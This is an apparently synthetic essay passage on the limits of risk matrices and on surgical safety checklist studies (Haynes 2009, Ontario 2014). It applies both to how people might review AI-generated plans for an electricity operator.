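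A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10 per cent. Very different risks can get the same rating. For example, if "rare" means less likely than 1 in 500 and "catastrophic" means over 1,000 deaths, a blackout is rated rare and catastrophic under both plan A and plan B, although it is a hundred times as likely under plan A. Two people can also give opposite ratings to the same risk, because each has to judge how severe an uncertain consequence is.

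A risk matrix can be worse than guessing. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 is high, and the two always add up to 0.75, so worse events are rarer. Risk is likelihood times severity.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 (low) | 0.35 (low) | 0.14 | Low |
| Second | 0.05 (low) | 0.70 (high) | 0.035 | Medium |

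The first hazard has four times the risk of the second but a lower rating. Under these assumptions, every hazard rated medium has a smaller risk than every hazard rated low. The matrix would always order such a pair incorrectly, while a coin toss would be right half the time. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) includes another of Cox's examples, in which a matrix based on an American military standard ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order.

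Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested the criticism on 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were much rarer (correlation −0.81), which is the kind of case Cox had warned about. The low category included risks that differed by a factor of about 1,000, but the matrix did not rate any of the 12 infections above one with a larger risk. The researchers found such an error only after they added invented infections that followed the same pattern.

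Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that a matrix can inform a decision but shouldn't determine it. This seems right for ordinary risks. It is less reassuring for plan review, where the severe events that remain are usually rare because operators have already prevented most of the likely disasters. A planner could also learn where the cell boundaries are.

Two almost equal risks can also get different verdicts if they fall on opposite sides of a veto threshold in the checklist. A reviewer should therefore keep the actual figures beside each verdict, never turn them into colours, and look more closely at any plan near a threshold, as the NRC does.

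### What checklists achieve in hospitals

Surgeons have tested a checklist on far more cases than any AI developer has. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced a 19-item list in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The surgical team goes through part of it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They check, for example, the patient's identity and allergies, and whether anyone has left a sponge inside.

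Hospitals around the world adopted the list. Ontario's health ministry required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of checklists, and *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compares results from before and after the change.

| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario study |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Cases before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
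| Death rate before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complication rate before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

Neither study had a control group. The eight hospitals collected data until they had about 500 patients each, introduced the list and collected data again. In Ontario, the researchers used two three-month periods of records from each hospital, one ending three months before it adopted a checklist and the other starting three months after.

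The fall in Ontario's death rate was small enough to be due to chance. If it was real, it amounts to about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which would be well worth the trouble. The results are compatible with anything from a 20 per cent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 per cent increase, but not with the death rate falling by almost half, as it did in the first study.

One explanation is that teams in Ontario ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Hospitals reported using a checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations after June 2010, but these were their own figures. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where the list was mandatory but teams fully completed it in only 39 per cent of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients whose teams had completed it. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because teams are more likely to skip the list in an emergency,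 when the patient is already in more danger. The Incidental Economist's post *When checklists work and when they don’t* argues that the Ontario result is hard to interpret because nobody measured whether teams used the list.

Lucian Leape, a former surgeon who studies patient safety, blames the failure on poor preparation. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), he says the list is a tool for making everyone in the room feel responsible for safety, which a government can't achieve by ordering hospitals to use it. He contrasts Ontario with a Michigan project to prevent infections from catheters, in which chief executives had to promise in writing to meet the team regularly and hospitals trained for five months before starting. According to The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*, the average infection rate in Michigan fell from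 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use.

The eight hospitals in the first study also had more help than most. The researchers told each one where it was falling short, visited it and helped to train its staff. But 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals also had a special programme for introducing the list, so lack of training can be the explanation only if most of those programmes were poor.

Another possibility is that the Ontario hospitals had less to gain. In the first study, 34 per cent of patients received all six of the basic safety measures that researchers tracked before the checklist was introduced, and 57 per cent did afterwards. Most of the fall in deaths was in the four hospitals in poorer countries, where the rate went from 2.1 to 1.0 per cent. In the four richer hospitals it went from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Ontario started at 0.71 per cent,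 so the richer hospitals are the fairer comparison, and using them makes the gap between the studies much smaller.

The first study may also have overestimated the benefit. Urbach and colleagues point out that people often work more carefully when they know someone is watching, and that journals are more likely to publish good results than disappointing ones. But Atul Gawande, who co-wrote the first study, suggested that the Ontario study had too few operations, too many simple cases and too short a period, according to Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change*. The objection about the number of operations is the weakest, because more than 200,000 would have been enough to reveal an effect as large as the one in the first study.

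Each explanation is probably partly true, but the evidence doesn't show how much each one matters. A checklist will probably help most where basic checks are often missing, as they may be with AI-generated plans, and help little if people fill it in alone at the end. The electricity operator could ask its engineers, the independent forecaster and a residents' representative to go through the five rows together before anyone sees a verdict. Each would have to say what they are least sure of, as a surgeon tells the team which step worries them.

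Researchers could test the plan checklist by giving reviewers old plans with dangerous steps hidden in them, and comparing how many the reviewers catch with and without it. This would give results much sooner than counting catastrophes, as surgeons count deaths, which won't be feasible because it would take too many plans. If 1 plan in 1,000 ended in a disaster without the checklist and 1 in 2,000 with it, researchers would need about 47,000 plans in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.
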